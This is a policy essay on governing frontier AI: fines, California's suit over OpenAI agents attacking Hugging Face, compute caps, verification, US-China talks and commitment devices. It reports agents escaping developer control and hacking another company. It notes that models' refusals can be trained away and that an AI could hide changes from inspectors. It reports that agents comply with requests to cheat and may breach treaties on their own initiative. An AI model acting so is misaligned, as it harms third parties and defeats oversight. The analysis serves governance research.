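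OpenAI's finance chief said that its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. On a full year at that rate, the fines compare as follows:

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3 percent | 11 days |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015 percent | 79 minutes |
| California | $1 million | 0.005 percent | 26 minutes |

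The European fine grows with the company, while the American ones matter less every year. But even the European fine is modest compared with what a developer can gain by launching early. If a new model brought in a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, launching it 55 days sooner would earn as much as the largest possible fine. The power to remove a model from a market of about 450 million people is a more serious threat, at least until a developer decides it can do without the European market.

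How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as the size of its fines. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so agents that break into another company's computers may fall outside that clause. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds similar doubt about the EU's reporting duty. OpenAI left one May 2026 incident unreported, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

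### California takes OpenAI to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on much older law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a claim states have also used against polluters and opioid sellers. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and hand over profits from the risky practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

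Nuisance law is useful here because it can cover what a company does before it releases anything. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

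The suit came nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a judgment could take years, while the Commerce Department needed only a letter to act. But Bonta has to prove his case in public and OpenAI can answer it, so if he wins, other developers will learn what the law requires of them. OpenAI is partly responsible for the slow pace if, as the complaint alleges, it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

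### Who could stop a training run?

Most of these laws apply to models that already exist. Three proposals would give someone the power to intervene earlier, or with more force.

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause but proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside each company, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would require a developer with a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei would also give government power over the pace of development, including the power to block risky training.

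Anthropic's earlier draft bill was more cautious. It would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the draft in October, and The Next Web (2026) described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop much more. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

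| Proposal | Who could block a model or training run | On what proof | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November plan | The government | Risk assessments, outside tests, reports from evaluators inside the company | The 60 to 90 day wait would start by itself; blocking would take an official decision |
| Anthropic's October draft | A court, if the government asked | An imminent catastrophic risk | As fast as the court ruled |
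| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress at first, then the new regulator | None for the pause; for the ban, proof that a system fits the definition | When the bill became law |

The October test would have been very hard to meet. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack until it was over, so no government lawyer could have shown a judge beforehand that it was imminent. The Sanders–Casar definition, by contrast, may be too easy to meet. Current models already beat most people at a wide range of intellectual tasks, so the ban might cover products on sale today, and judges would have to decide what counts as a "broad range."

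Amodei's waiting period is the best designed of these ideas because, as with snapback, the delay is automatic and nobody has to prove danger first. Someone still has to decide when a model is "much stronger", and the company will have most of the evidence, so the rule depends heavily on the evaluators inside the company. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its shares rose about 8 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not panic about the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

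Congress also has a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It focuses on disclosure and independent evaluation, and the Foundation for American Innovation praises it for leaving technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be outdated. But evaluation alone may not bind anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that under one proposed federal framework, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

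### Can the government do the job?

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). A large company can afford auditors and resident evaluators that a small rival can't, and a company that helps to write a law knows where its gaps are. The October draft gives the charge some weight, since it set a high bar for government action and would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to reword the part on state laws. But a waiting period triggered by a big jump in ability falls hardest on whoever is ahead, and a revenue threshold like California's spares small companies. The risk of capture is a good reason to read each clause of such proposals with suspicion, but it doesn't show that having no law would be better.

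The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, worries about the reverse, that politicians will capture the companies. It predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The events of June make this prediction hard to dismiss. In response, Conner would require public disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, and perhaps let Congress overturn it.

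Regulators also depend on the companies for knowledge. Officials had examined Fable 5 before its launch, but the warning that changed their minds reportedly came from Amazon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relied on existing budgets and left the resources for its technical work unclear. This problem looks easier to fix than the others because the United States has only about five frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than private ones.

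Strict rules might also push AI work abroad. The day after the Commerce Department's letter, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory. The White House framework does not cover models that anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Still, customers can switch to a foreign product more easily than a leading developer can move abroad. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to relocate thousands of staff and find data centres on a scale that few countries can offer, and US export law could stop them from taking their models. National law can therefore bind a particular company quite well, but stopping a foreign rival from catching up would take an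 agreement between states.

The hardest objection is that the government wants the technology for itself. Three days after his executive order, Trump directed the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The Defense Department punished Anthropic for insisting on limits. A government in a race with China could treat a useful developer as leniently as the Western powers treated Italy after 1947.

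A government is not a single actor. A developer that had made itself indispensable to the Pentagon would still have to answer to California's attorney general, the European Commission and federal judges, who have no military need for its next model. Congress could pass a law overriding state laws, which would remove some of the enforcers with the least reason to go easy on a company that the military needs.

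## Could rival states enforce limits on AI development?

The US government can order an American company to switch off a model, but it can't order a Chinese company to do so, and no one can give the US government such an order. Limits on both countries would have to come from an agreement between them. In 2026 the United States and China began formal talks on AI. By late November they had promised to keep talking and to warn each other about incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on the AI it could build.

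### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The talks go back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. In September, just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, American officials announced plans for a line for warnings about AI incidents, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy describe in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

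By the end of the visit, the United States and China had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the White House and China's State Council. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government can also report only the incidents it knows about, and even OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face in time.

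The rest is less definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this to "any military decisions" in one sentence and only to major operations in another, which would be a much narrower promise. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

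Trump doesn't seem eager to go further. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that such tools would let the US and China check on each other without having to trust each other.

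### From a rule to evidence

Before inspectors can check compliance with a ban on dangerous AI, governments have to turn the ban into something measurable, such as a ceiling on the computing used to train a model or a test that every model must pass before release. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that the measurable rule may miss the danger it was meant to prevent. For example, a state could prove that it had kept to a computing ceiling that was set too high to prevent dangerous AI.

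Once there is a rule, they divide the checking into four questions:

1. Did the state train and run its declared models in the way it says?
2. Do those models have the properties it claims, such as a particular score on a safety test?
3. Does the declared work account for everything its known data centres did?
4. Does it have hidden data centres, or scattered groups of chips large enough to break the rule?

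The first two concern whether a declaration is true, and the last two concern what it leaves out. For evidence, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The proposal draws on earlier research and eighteen expert interviews.

| Layer | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip has run | A state may not trust a rival's chip designs |
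| Network taps | The data that chips send one another | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and similar readings, to compare with the declared work | Inspectors need secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | A few loyal people may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents, hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

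In their view, any one of the six layers could verify compliance without the others if it were fully developed. With all six in place, a cheat who defeats one could still be caught by another.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on how to verify such limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, describes how governments could turn broad goals into checkable claims, and sorts verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers' agreement doesn't commit either government, but negotiators could start from their shared vocabulary.

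### Which methods are ready?

The verification methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, and intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in.

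Most of the technical methods need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart's best prospect is one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both estimates count from the start of the work, so starting later means finishing later. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues wrote that the methods varied in maturity and still needed more research and testing.

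As a rough calculation, suppose each of the six layers would catch a given violation 40 percent of the time, independently of the others. Together they would miss it less than 5 percent of the time. In the meantime, the three layers that rely on people would miss it 22 percent of the time on their own. Those three may not be independent, since the engineers who decline to blow the whistle are the same ones who will lie in interviews. If whistleblowing and interviews amount to one layer, the miss rate rises to 36 percent.

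Still, informers have exposed violations that inspectors missed. In 1926, German Social Democrats revealed their army's secret work in the Soviet Union. It is hard to predict whether a Chinese or American engineer would take that risk today, particularly in a country that would treat it as treason.

### A cap on training compute

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller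 runs unrestricted.

This limit is severe, at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model carries serious risks. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Existing models could stay in use. The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

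If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful training operations per second, a realistic rate, sixteen of them would take about four years to reach the cap, and ten thousand would take a little over two days.

In a monitored data centre with those 10,000 chips, the owner declares how many chips it has and what each one did. It might declare, for example, that nearly all of them spent the year answering questions for users of an existing model. Inspectors count the chips and check samples of the declared work. They might re-run part of a job on a computer that both countries trust, or compare the site's power use with what the declared work should need. They then add up the hours and check whether enough are unexplained to hide a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

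Inspectors can leave only a tiny share of the computation unverified. In a year, the 10,000 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors verify 98 percent of that, the other 2 percent is still three times the cap. To rule out a violation, they have to account for about 99.4 percent, or 99.94 percent at a site ten times as large. Scher and Thiergart accept that this is difficult when a government is trying to deceive the inspectors, and they doubt that readings such as power use could reliably distinguish one kind of work from another.

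They think a cruder method is promising. Training a large model on many chips requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text does not. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve users but would be very inefficient for large training runs, and inspectors would not need to see the model or its code.

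### Finding a hidden site

Accounting for known data centres would not detect a forbidden training run somewhere else. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would draw roughly 14 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory, so satellite pictures and electricity records might not reveal it. The owner could also split the chips between several buildings and train across all of them.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each one at the factory and periodically check that it is where its owner says it is. Data centers can be built anywhere, but a missing batch of 10,000 chips would alert inspectors to a possible violation even if nobody knew where the chips had gone. Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

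This works well for new chips and less well for the millions that companies have already sold. An AI treaty would start without a reliable count, as the inspections in Germany did after 1919.

The narrow supply chain may not last either. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the American chips it can still buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as data centres. American export controls make chips easier to track by keeping more of them in fewer countries, but they also give China a reason to develop a supply chain that outsiders can't see.

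### Detection has to beat breakout

Exceeding the cap doesn't by itself give a country an advantage that others can't reverse. If gaining one took a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 231 days, which is its breakout time. The other side would have to find the site, agree on what the evidence means and act before then.

If agreeing and acting take three months, that leaves between four and five months for detection. If the chance of finding the site is 20 percent each month, the chance of finding it within four months is 59 percent. If better algorithms then halve the computing needed, breakout takes less than four months, which leaves under a month for detection and cuts the chance of finding the site in time by about two-thirds, to at most 20 percent.

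This is a good reason to set the cap far below the level that anyone considers dangerous. If the cap were 5 × 10²⁵, a country could complete half of the 10²⁶ run before it broke any rule, and the others would have half as long to react. Scher and colleagues give a different reason for a low cap, which is that nobody knows where the danger begins.

Open defiance may be a bigger danger than a hidden site. A country with 100,000 H100s in declared data centres could expel the inspectors and finish the same run in 23 days. Everyone would know on the first day, so better detection would not help. The Iran nuclear deal allowed 24 days just to settle a dispute over access to one site.

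A compute cap leaves the chips in place, much as New START left each side with its stored warheads, so a state could break the cap with chips it already has. Slow connections between groups of chips would presumably delay a violation, because the violator would have to rewire the data center first. For protection beyond that delay, the other parties would have to decide their response in advance or rely on chips that can enforce a limit themselves.

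### Who would punish the United States or China?

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with enough power or influence over AI could join later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement follows the distribution of power. They also want few countries to have a say in changing the rules, so that they can be updated as the technology changes.

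Such a council could be effective against everyone else, because few governments could hold out for long against the United States and China acting together. The paper predicts that other countries will join once they understand the risks, and proposes offering them security and access to AI infrastructure. Economic sanctions could persuade reluctant countries.

A two-member council is much less suited to restraining its own founders, because neither can outvote the other. If an accused member keeps its vote, the council is deadlocked, and if it loses its vote, its rival becomes the only judge. The draft treaty partly allows for this by supporting each power's own efforts to check on the other. In practice, the United States and China would judge each other, as rivals have done under most arms treaties.

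The injured party would then need an effective punishment. China could stop selling rare earths, which got results in 2025. The United States could cut off chips, but it already withholds the best ones and China is buying few of the rest, so Washington has less left to threaten. The UN sanctions reimposed on Iran in 2025 had the same problem. A cyberattack or missile strike on a data centre might stop a training run but could also start a war between nuclear powers.

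The obvious penalty for breaking the treaty is to resume training, much as the naval powers would have resumed building battleships. However, a government that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone also believes that a renewed race could kill everyone, including its own people, so a rival would doubt its threat to resume. The threat is more believable from a government that mainly fears falling behind, but that government is also more likely to break the treaty.

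Timing makes this worse because, if the violator gains a decisive advantage first, nobody may be able to punish it, as with Fearon's gunslingers. Almost all the deterrence therefore has to come from the chance of stopping a violation before it succeeds.

An agreement between the United States and China could still be worth having. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, whereas a joint pause that did not bind other countries might last a couple of years. Slower progress on both sides would also make a preventive attack of the kind Powell models less likely. But both governments would have to want the pause and keep wanting it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

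### Secrecy, better algorithms and sovereignty

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between inspection and secrecy applies to AI too, because an inspector who can check a company's training run may also learn how to copy it. An article in Lawfare suggests that cryptography could largely remove the problem. One country would run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, along with proof that it used that program and the right data. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calling for tamper-evident records of what a model did that an outsider could check without seeing the model's weights.

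This answer is strong when the secret is a model or its training data, but weaker for physical secrets, such as where a military data centre is and how well it is guarded. Cryptography also has to run on chips, and China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a hidden flaw in the other's. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest separate devices that both sides have examined. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

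A compute cap also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ cap in a little over four years. To address this, the draft treaty lets the parties change the thresholds and bans research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification.

The ban on research is probably the weakest part of the plan. Inspectors can count chips, but a new algorithm may begin as an idea that a few people discuss. Forbidding them to work on it would seriously restrict science in any country, and outsiders would probably struggle to tell whether they had obeyed. Without the ban, though, the cap would have to keep falling, and it would restrict more and more harmless work. Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would have been technically sufficient in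 November 2025 but warned that progress could make it less so, and models have improved a great deal since then.

The cap also covers only training. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover how developers refine and run models after that. Thousands of copies of a permitted model working together might do things that nothing in its training run indicated.

Governments may refuse to let foreigners supervise their industries, as Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest. But verification may be less intrusive than it sounds. In one design, a chip's response time to signals from servers around the world would show roughly where it is, so nobody would have to enter the building. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the devices, so that no one country could misuse them.

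But the draft treaty would cover much more than very large projects. A limit of sixteen chips would also affect universities, hospitals and small companies, and someone would have to make sure that no warehouse anywhere held more chips than allowed. The draft leaves much of that work to each country's own police and intelligence services. A government that meant to cheat would then be responsible for detecting its own violations, and the only outside checks would be its rival's spies and occasional foreign inspections.

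Smaller countries have the strongest grounds to object on sovereignty. They would give up advanced AI under rules that two much stronger states wrote and could change, and they would have no comparable way to hold either state to those rules. The United States and China are far less friendly with each other than France and Germany were when they excused each other from the EU's deficit rules, but they might still agree one day that a higher limit suited them both.

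## Could a leading state make its AI promises hard to break?

A cap on computing would limit rival states together. Suppose instead that one state expects to pull far ahead in AI, doesn't mean to stop, and wants the others to believe that it won't use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine this case with the United States as the leader. They consider a lead that amounts to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let a state get its way in any contest, military or otherwise, and stay in that position indefinitely. They define *trampling* as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival.

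They think AI may never give anyone this much power, partly because the leader would have to be able to survive nuclear retaliation. But a rival that believes the advantage is coming may attack first, as the declining state does in Powell's model. The United States would therefore have a selfish reason to reassure it. Pointing out that private companies build the models would not help much, because Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

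The power shift problem is severe here, because a trillion-dollar fine might be small for a state whose economy AI had made many times larger. The type shift problem is also severe, because leaders may leave office, or change their minds once conquest is easy. No American official has ever held such power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how one would use it.

### Four ways to pay for trust

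Words are cheap, so a state that wants others to believe it usually has to put something at stake. Patell and Guest sort these costs into four kinds:

| Signal | When the state pays | If it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would cost it its reputation |
| Sunk cost | At once | It has still paid | Building a base in an ally's country |
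| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | It still pays | Running that base every year |
| Reducible cost | At once | It gets the money back | A deposit |

The paper's appendix models a leader that may be restrained or aggressive and a rival that can't tell which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that war now gives each side −4 and peace gives each side 0. If the leader uses its advantage against the rival, the rival gets −20, while the leader gets 10 if it is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained.

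Suppose a leader can sacrifice 3 to show goodwill and avoid being attacked. A restrained leader will do so because it would lose more in a war. An aggressive leader will do so even more readily, because it expects to gain 10 later and finish 7 ahead. The aggressive leader would give up as much as 14 to avoid being attacked, while the restrained leader would give up at most 4. Any sacrifice large enough to expose an aggressive leader is therefore one that a restrained leader would also refuse. Instalments fail for the same reason, since the leader makes them whether or not it mistreats anyone.

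Tying hands can work, though an aggressive leader will imitate this signal too. Suppose such a leader would gain 10 by trampling its rival. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 6, it makes the promise, waits, then tramples its rival and comes out 4 ahead. If the penalty is 12, it still makes the promise, because that prevents the war, but it keeps its word, because trampling would leave it 2 worse off. The rival never learns which kind of leader it faced, but with the larger penalty it doesn't need to, because both kinds keep the promise.

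The signal does expose the aggressor in one exceptional case. Suppose an aggressive leader thinks that leaving its advantage unused would reduce its payoff by 5, because the rival might catch up. If the penalty is more than 14, the leader prefers an immediate war to either keeping or breaking the promise. It therefore refuses to promise, which reveals its intentions but also brings on the war everyone was trying to avoid.

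The type shift problem matters most when the penalty is too small to deter aggressive leaders. Suppose the penalty is 6 and the rival is sure that today's leaders are restrained, but sees a chance *p* that aggressive ones will replace them before their state gains its advantage. The rival loses 20*p* on average by waiting and 4 by going to war, so it attacks if *p* is above 20 percent. A penalty of 12 would still deter the new leaders unless they valued domination at more than 12.

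Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty to make a leading state keep its AI promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments punish bad faith by refusing later deals, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need any. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its word, since ruling a resentful world is less pleasant than leading a prosperous one, but that this probably wouldn't be enough to stop it from breaking a promise.

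They suggest giving Congress more say over a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or limit retaliation, to make one politically harder to launch. Such a rule would need careful wording. A 2014 war powers bill, which never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI-run weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

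### Chips as a deposit

A leader could hand over a deposit that it gets back only if it keeps its word. In the model, a deposit of 12 gives the leader as much reason to do so as the threat of losing 12 in reputation, and it doesn't depend on what voters or allies think. But the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so it would want to know beforehand that the amount will satisfy the rival.

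Patell and Guest propose that the United States house a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely to train and run its models. If the United States trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

For most deposits, the parties would have to decide when to return them. If the United States recovered its money on a fixed date, or when its AI reached a certain level, it could wait until then and attack the next day. The chips could stay abroad for good, because their owner could use them all along. Another option is to return a deposit only some years after the United States reaches a given level of AI, which would give its rivals a period of relative safety to negotiate or catch up.

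Setting the amount is harder. A deposit of 12 deters a leader that could gain 10, but not if AI later doubles the possible gain to 20. The deposit could grow with the American economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. But a government bent on conquest seems unlikely to stop for fear of losing the Declaration of Independence. Chips also age quickly, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones, and a later government could stop sending them.

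The last difficulty is that a state strong enough to defeat its rivals might take the chips back by force. If the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone. But the host would then have to defy a country that had just shown it could defeat a great power. Few governments would be willing to do that, and even fewer could convince China that they would.

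### Weapons with locks

An *active shield* is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in the 1980s. A country whose arsenal mostly worked this way could defend itself but not strike first. Its rivals would need proof that the restriction was real, that nobody could remove it, and that the country was not secretly building ordinary weapons.

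The lock also has to detect an attack, but the owner might fake an attack on itself to release its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. In negotiations, each government would favour whichever test it privately knew how to fool.

Patell and Guest think a geographical lock would be easier to agree on, because a missile can determine its location more reliably than it can determine who started a war. They imagine a long-range nuclear missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But such a missile couldn't be used to retaliate either, so no nuclear power would put this lock on the weapons it relies on to deter attack. The lock might suit drones or shorter-range weapons better.

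*Automatic degradation* leaves the weapons unlocked but attaches a penalty to their misuse. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike might cut the power to American military data centres. This resembles the snapback in the Iran deal, but a false alarm would be far more dangerous, because an enemy that could fake the evidence could switch off American defences just before attacking. A human override would reduce that danger, but a government that meant to break its promise could use the override too.

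Patell and Guest call all these mechanisms speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and they aren't sure that it should.

### Taking the option away

Penalties discourage trampling but leave it possible. A *foreclosure guarantee* would make it very difficult or impossible. An active shield would do this if it covered the whole arsenal. The more ambitious version applies to the AI itself. American models would either lack the abilities needed for trampling, such as designing a new kind of weapon, or refuse to use them, no matter who gave the order.

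Developers can't yet steer their models that reliably. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI hadn't intended them to. Leaving out the dangerous abilities is no easier. They tend to appear as a model becomes more capable in general, so developers would have to find and suppress them.

A rival would also need proof that no dangerous model is running anywhere, which is hard to give when data centres can be hidden. Even a model that passed every test might not stay harmless, since anyone who holds its weights can cheaply train away its refusals. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, adds that an AI system could secretly change something in the outside world and then make its own workings perfectly readable, so inspectors who looked only at the system would miss the change.

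An AI that refuses all military work can still contribute to weapons through its useful inventions. It might discover a stronger material or a better way to guide small aircraft, and human engineers could use either to build weapons. A guarantee that ruled this out would forbid much of the research that makes powerful AI worth having.

AI systems help build their successors, so the guarantee would last only if each model refused to help build a successor without it. This conflicts with the basic safety precaution that people should be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A model that protected its guarantee from every future government would also prevent them from correcting any mistake in it.

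### Rules built into chips

Putting the limits in the hardware may be easier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor can prove to other countries what the chip has done, or stop the chip from doing something forbidden. Two blocs that distrusted each other's designs could each build a casing, with one inside the other. The technology may take several years to develop.

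Countries would probably disagree over what the chips should guarantee. A *sovereignty guarantee* would let the leader keep advancing as long as it didn't threaten other countries' security, for instance by making their nuclear weapons useless. A *balance of power guarantee* would keep it from getting too far ahead, perhaps by capping its computing or making it share its best models. The leader would prefer the first. Aarne and Petrie point out that a weaker state has good reason to hold out for the second while it still has some leverage. By the time the leader invents a weapon that the sovereignty guarantee doesn't cover, the weaker state may be too far behind to object.

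The hardware could support an agreement in two ways. Under a *verification-based* agreement, the chips only report how they are used. A state can break the rules whenever it likes, but the others soon find out and can break them too. Under a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone. A state that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new chips without the locks, which would give the others time to react.

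The ruleset is safer against a state that openly changes its policy, because a new president couldn't abandon the agreement overnight. But one state could secretly find a flaw that unlocks its own chips. Its rival's chips would still obey the rules, and the cheating state could refuse to approve any change that would free them. Verification can collapse more suddenly, since both sides have unrestricted chips ready to use, but neither side would begin the race with restricted chips.

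Aarne and Petrie put this into a simple model of two blocs. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and count defeat and catastrophe both as 0. If *W* is the value of winning a race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* the chance that the first to cheat wins, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, *p* has to stay below about 74 percent. If verification exposes a cheat early enough to limit *p* to 60 percent, cheating is worth 0.81 and the agreement holds. If a secret flaw in a ruleset raises *p* to 90 percent, cheating is worth about 1.2 and the agreement fails. So they think verification would probably be the more stable of the two. They make an exception for a world in which a few hours of rule-breaking could win a decisive advantage, because detection would come too late, but in April 2025 they did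 not find that plausible.

In the model, a state that is already far ahead has less reason to sign. With the value of winning, *W*, still at 1.5, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. If *W* were 2, the risk would have to exceed 37 percent. The weaker side could offer concessions to make signing more attractive. But the model assumes that defeat by a human rival is no better than catastrophe, and a government that thought defeat was better would be more tempted to race than these figures suggest.

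### AI that obeys a treaty

A state could also train its AI to keep the state's promises. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states deploy agents that carry out their government's orders unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for clauses that might apply, work out what they mean, estimate the risk of a breach, and refuse if that risk was too high. For example, a treaty might forbid agents to attack another country's critical infrastructure or support a coup there.

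The paper's main concern is AI agents that are loyal to their government and indifferent to the law. A human official who receives an illegal order may balk, leak it to a newspaper or fear prison, but an AI agent has no career to lose. In experiments the paper cites, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Agents might also break a treaty on their own initiative to help their government, and other countries couldn't easily tell whether anyone had ordered it.

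An AI agent that could refuse orders would serve somewhat like the English ministers after 1688. But ministers refused because Parliament could ruin them, while the agent would refuse because of its training, which its own government can normally change.

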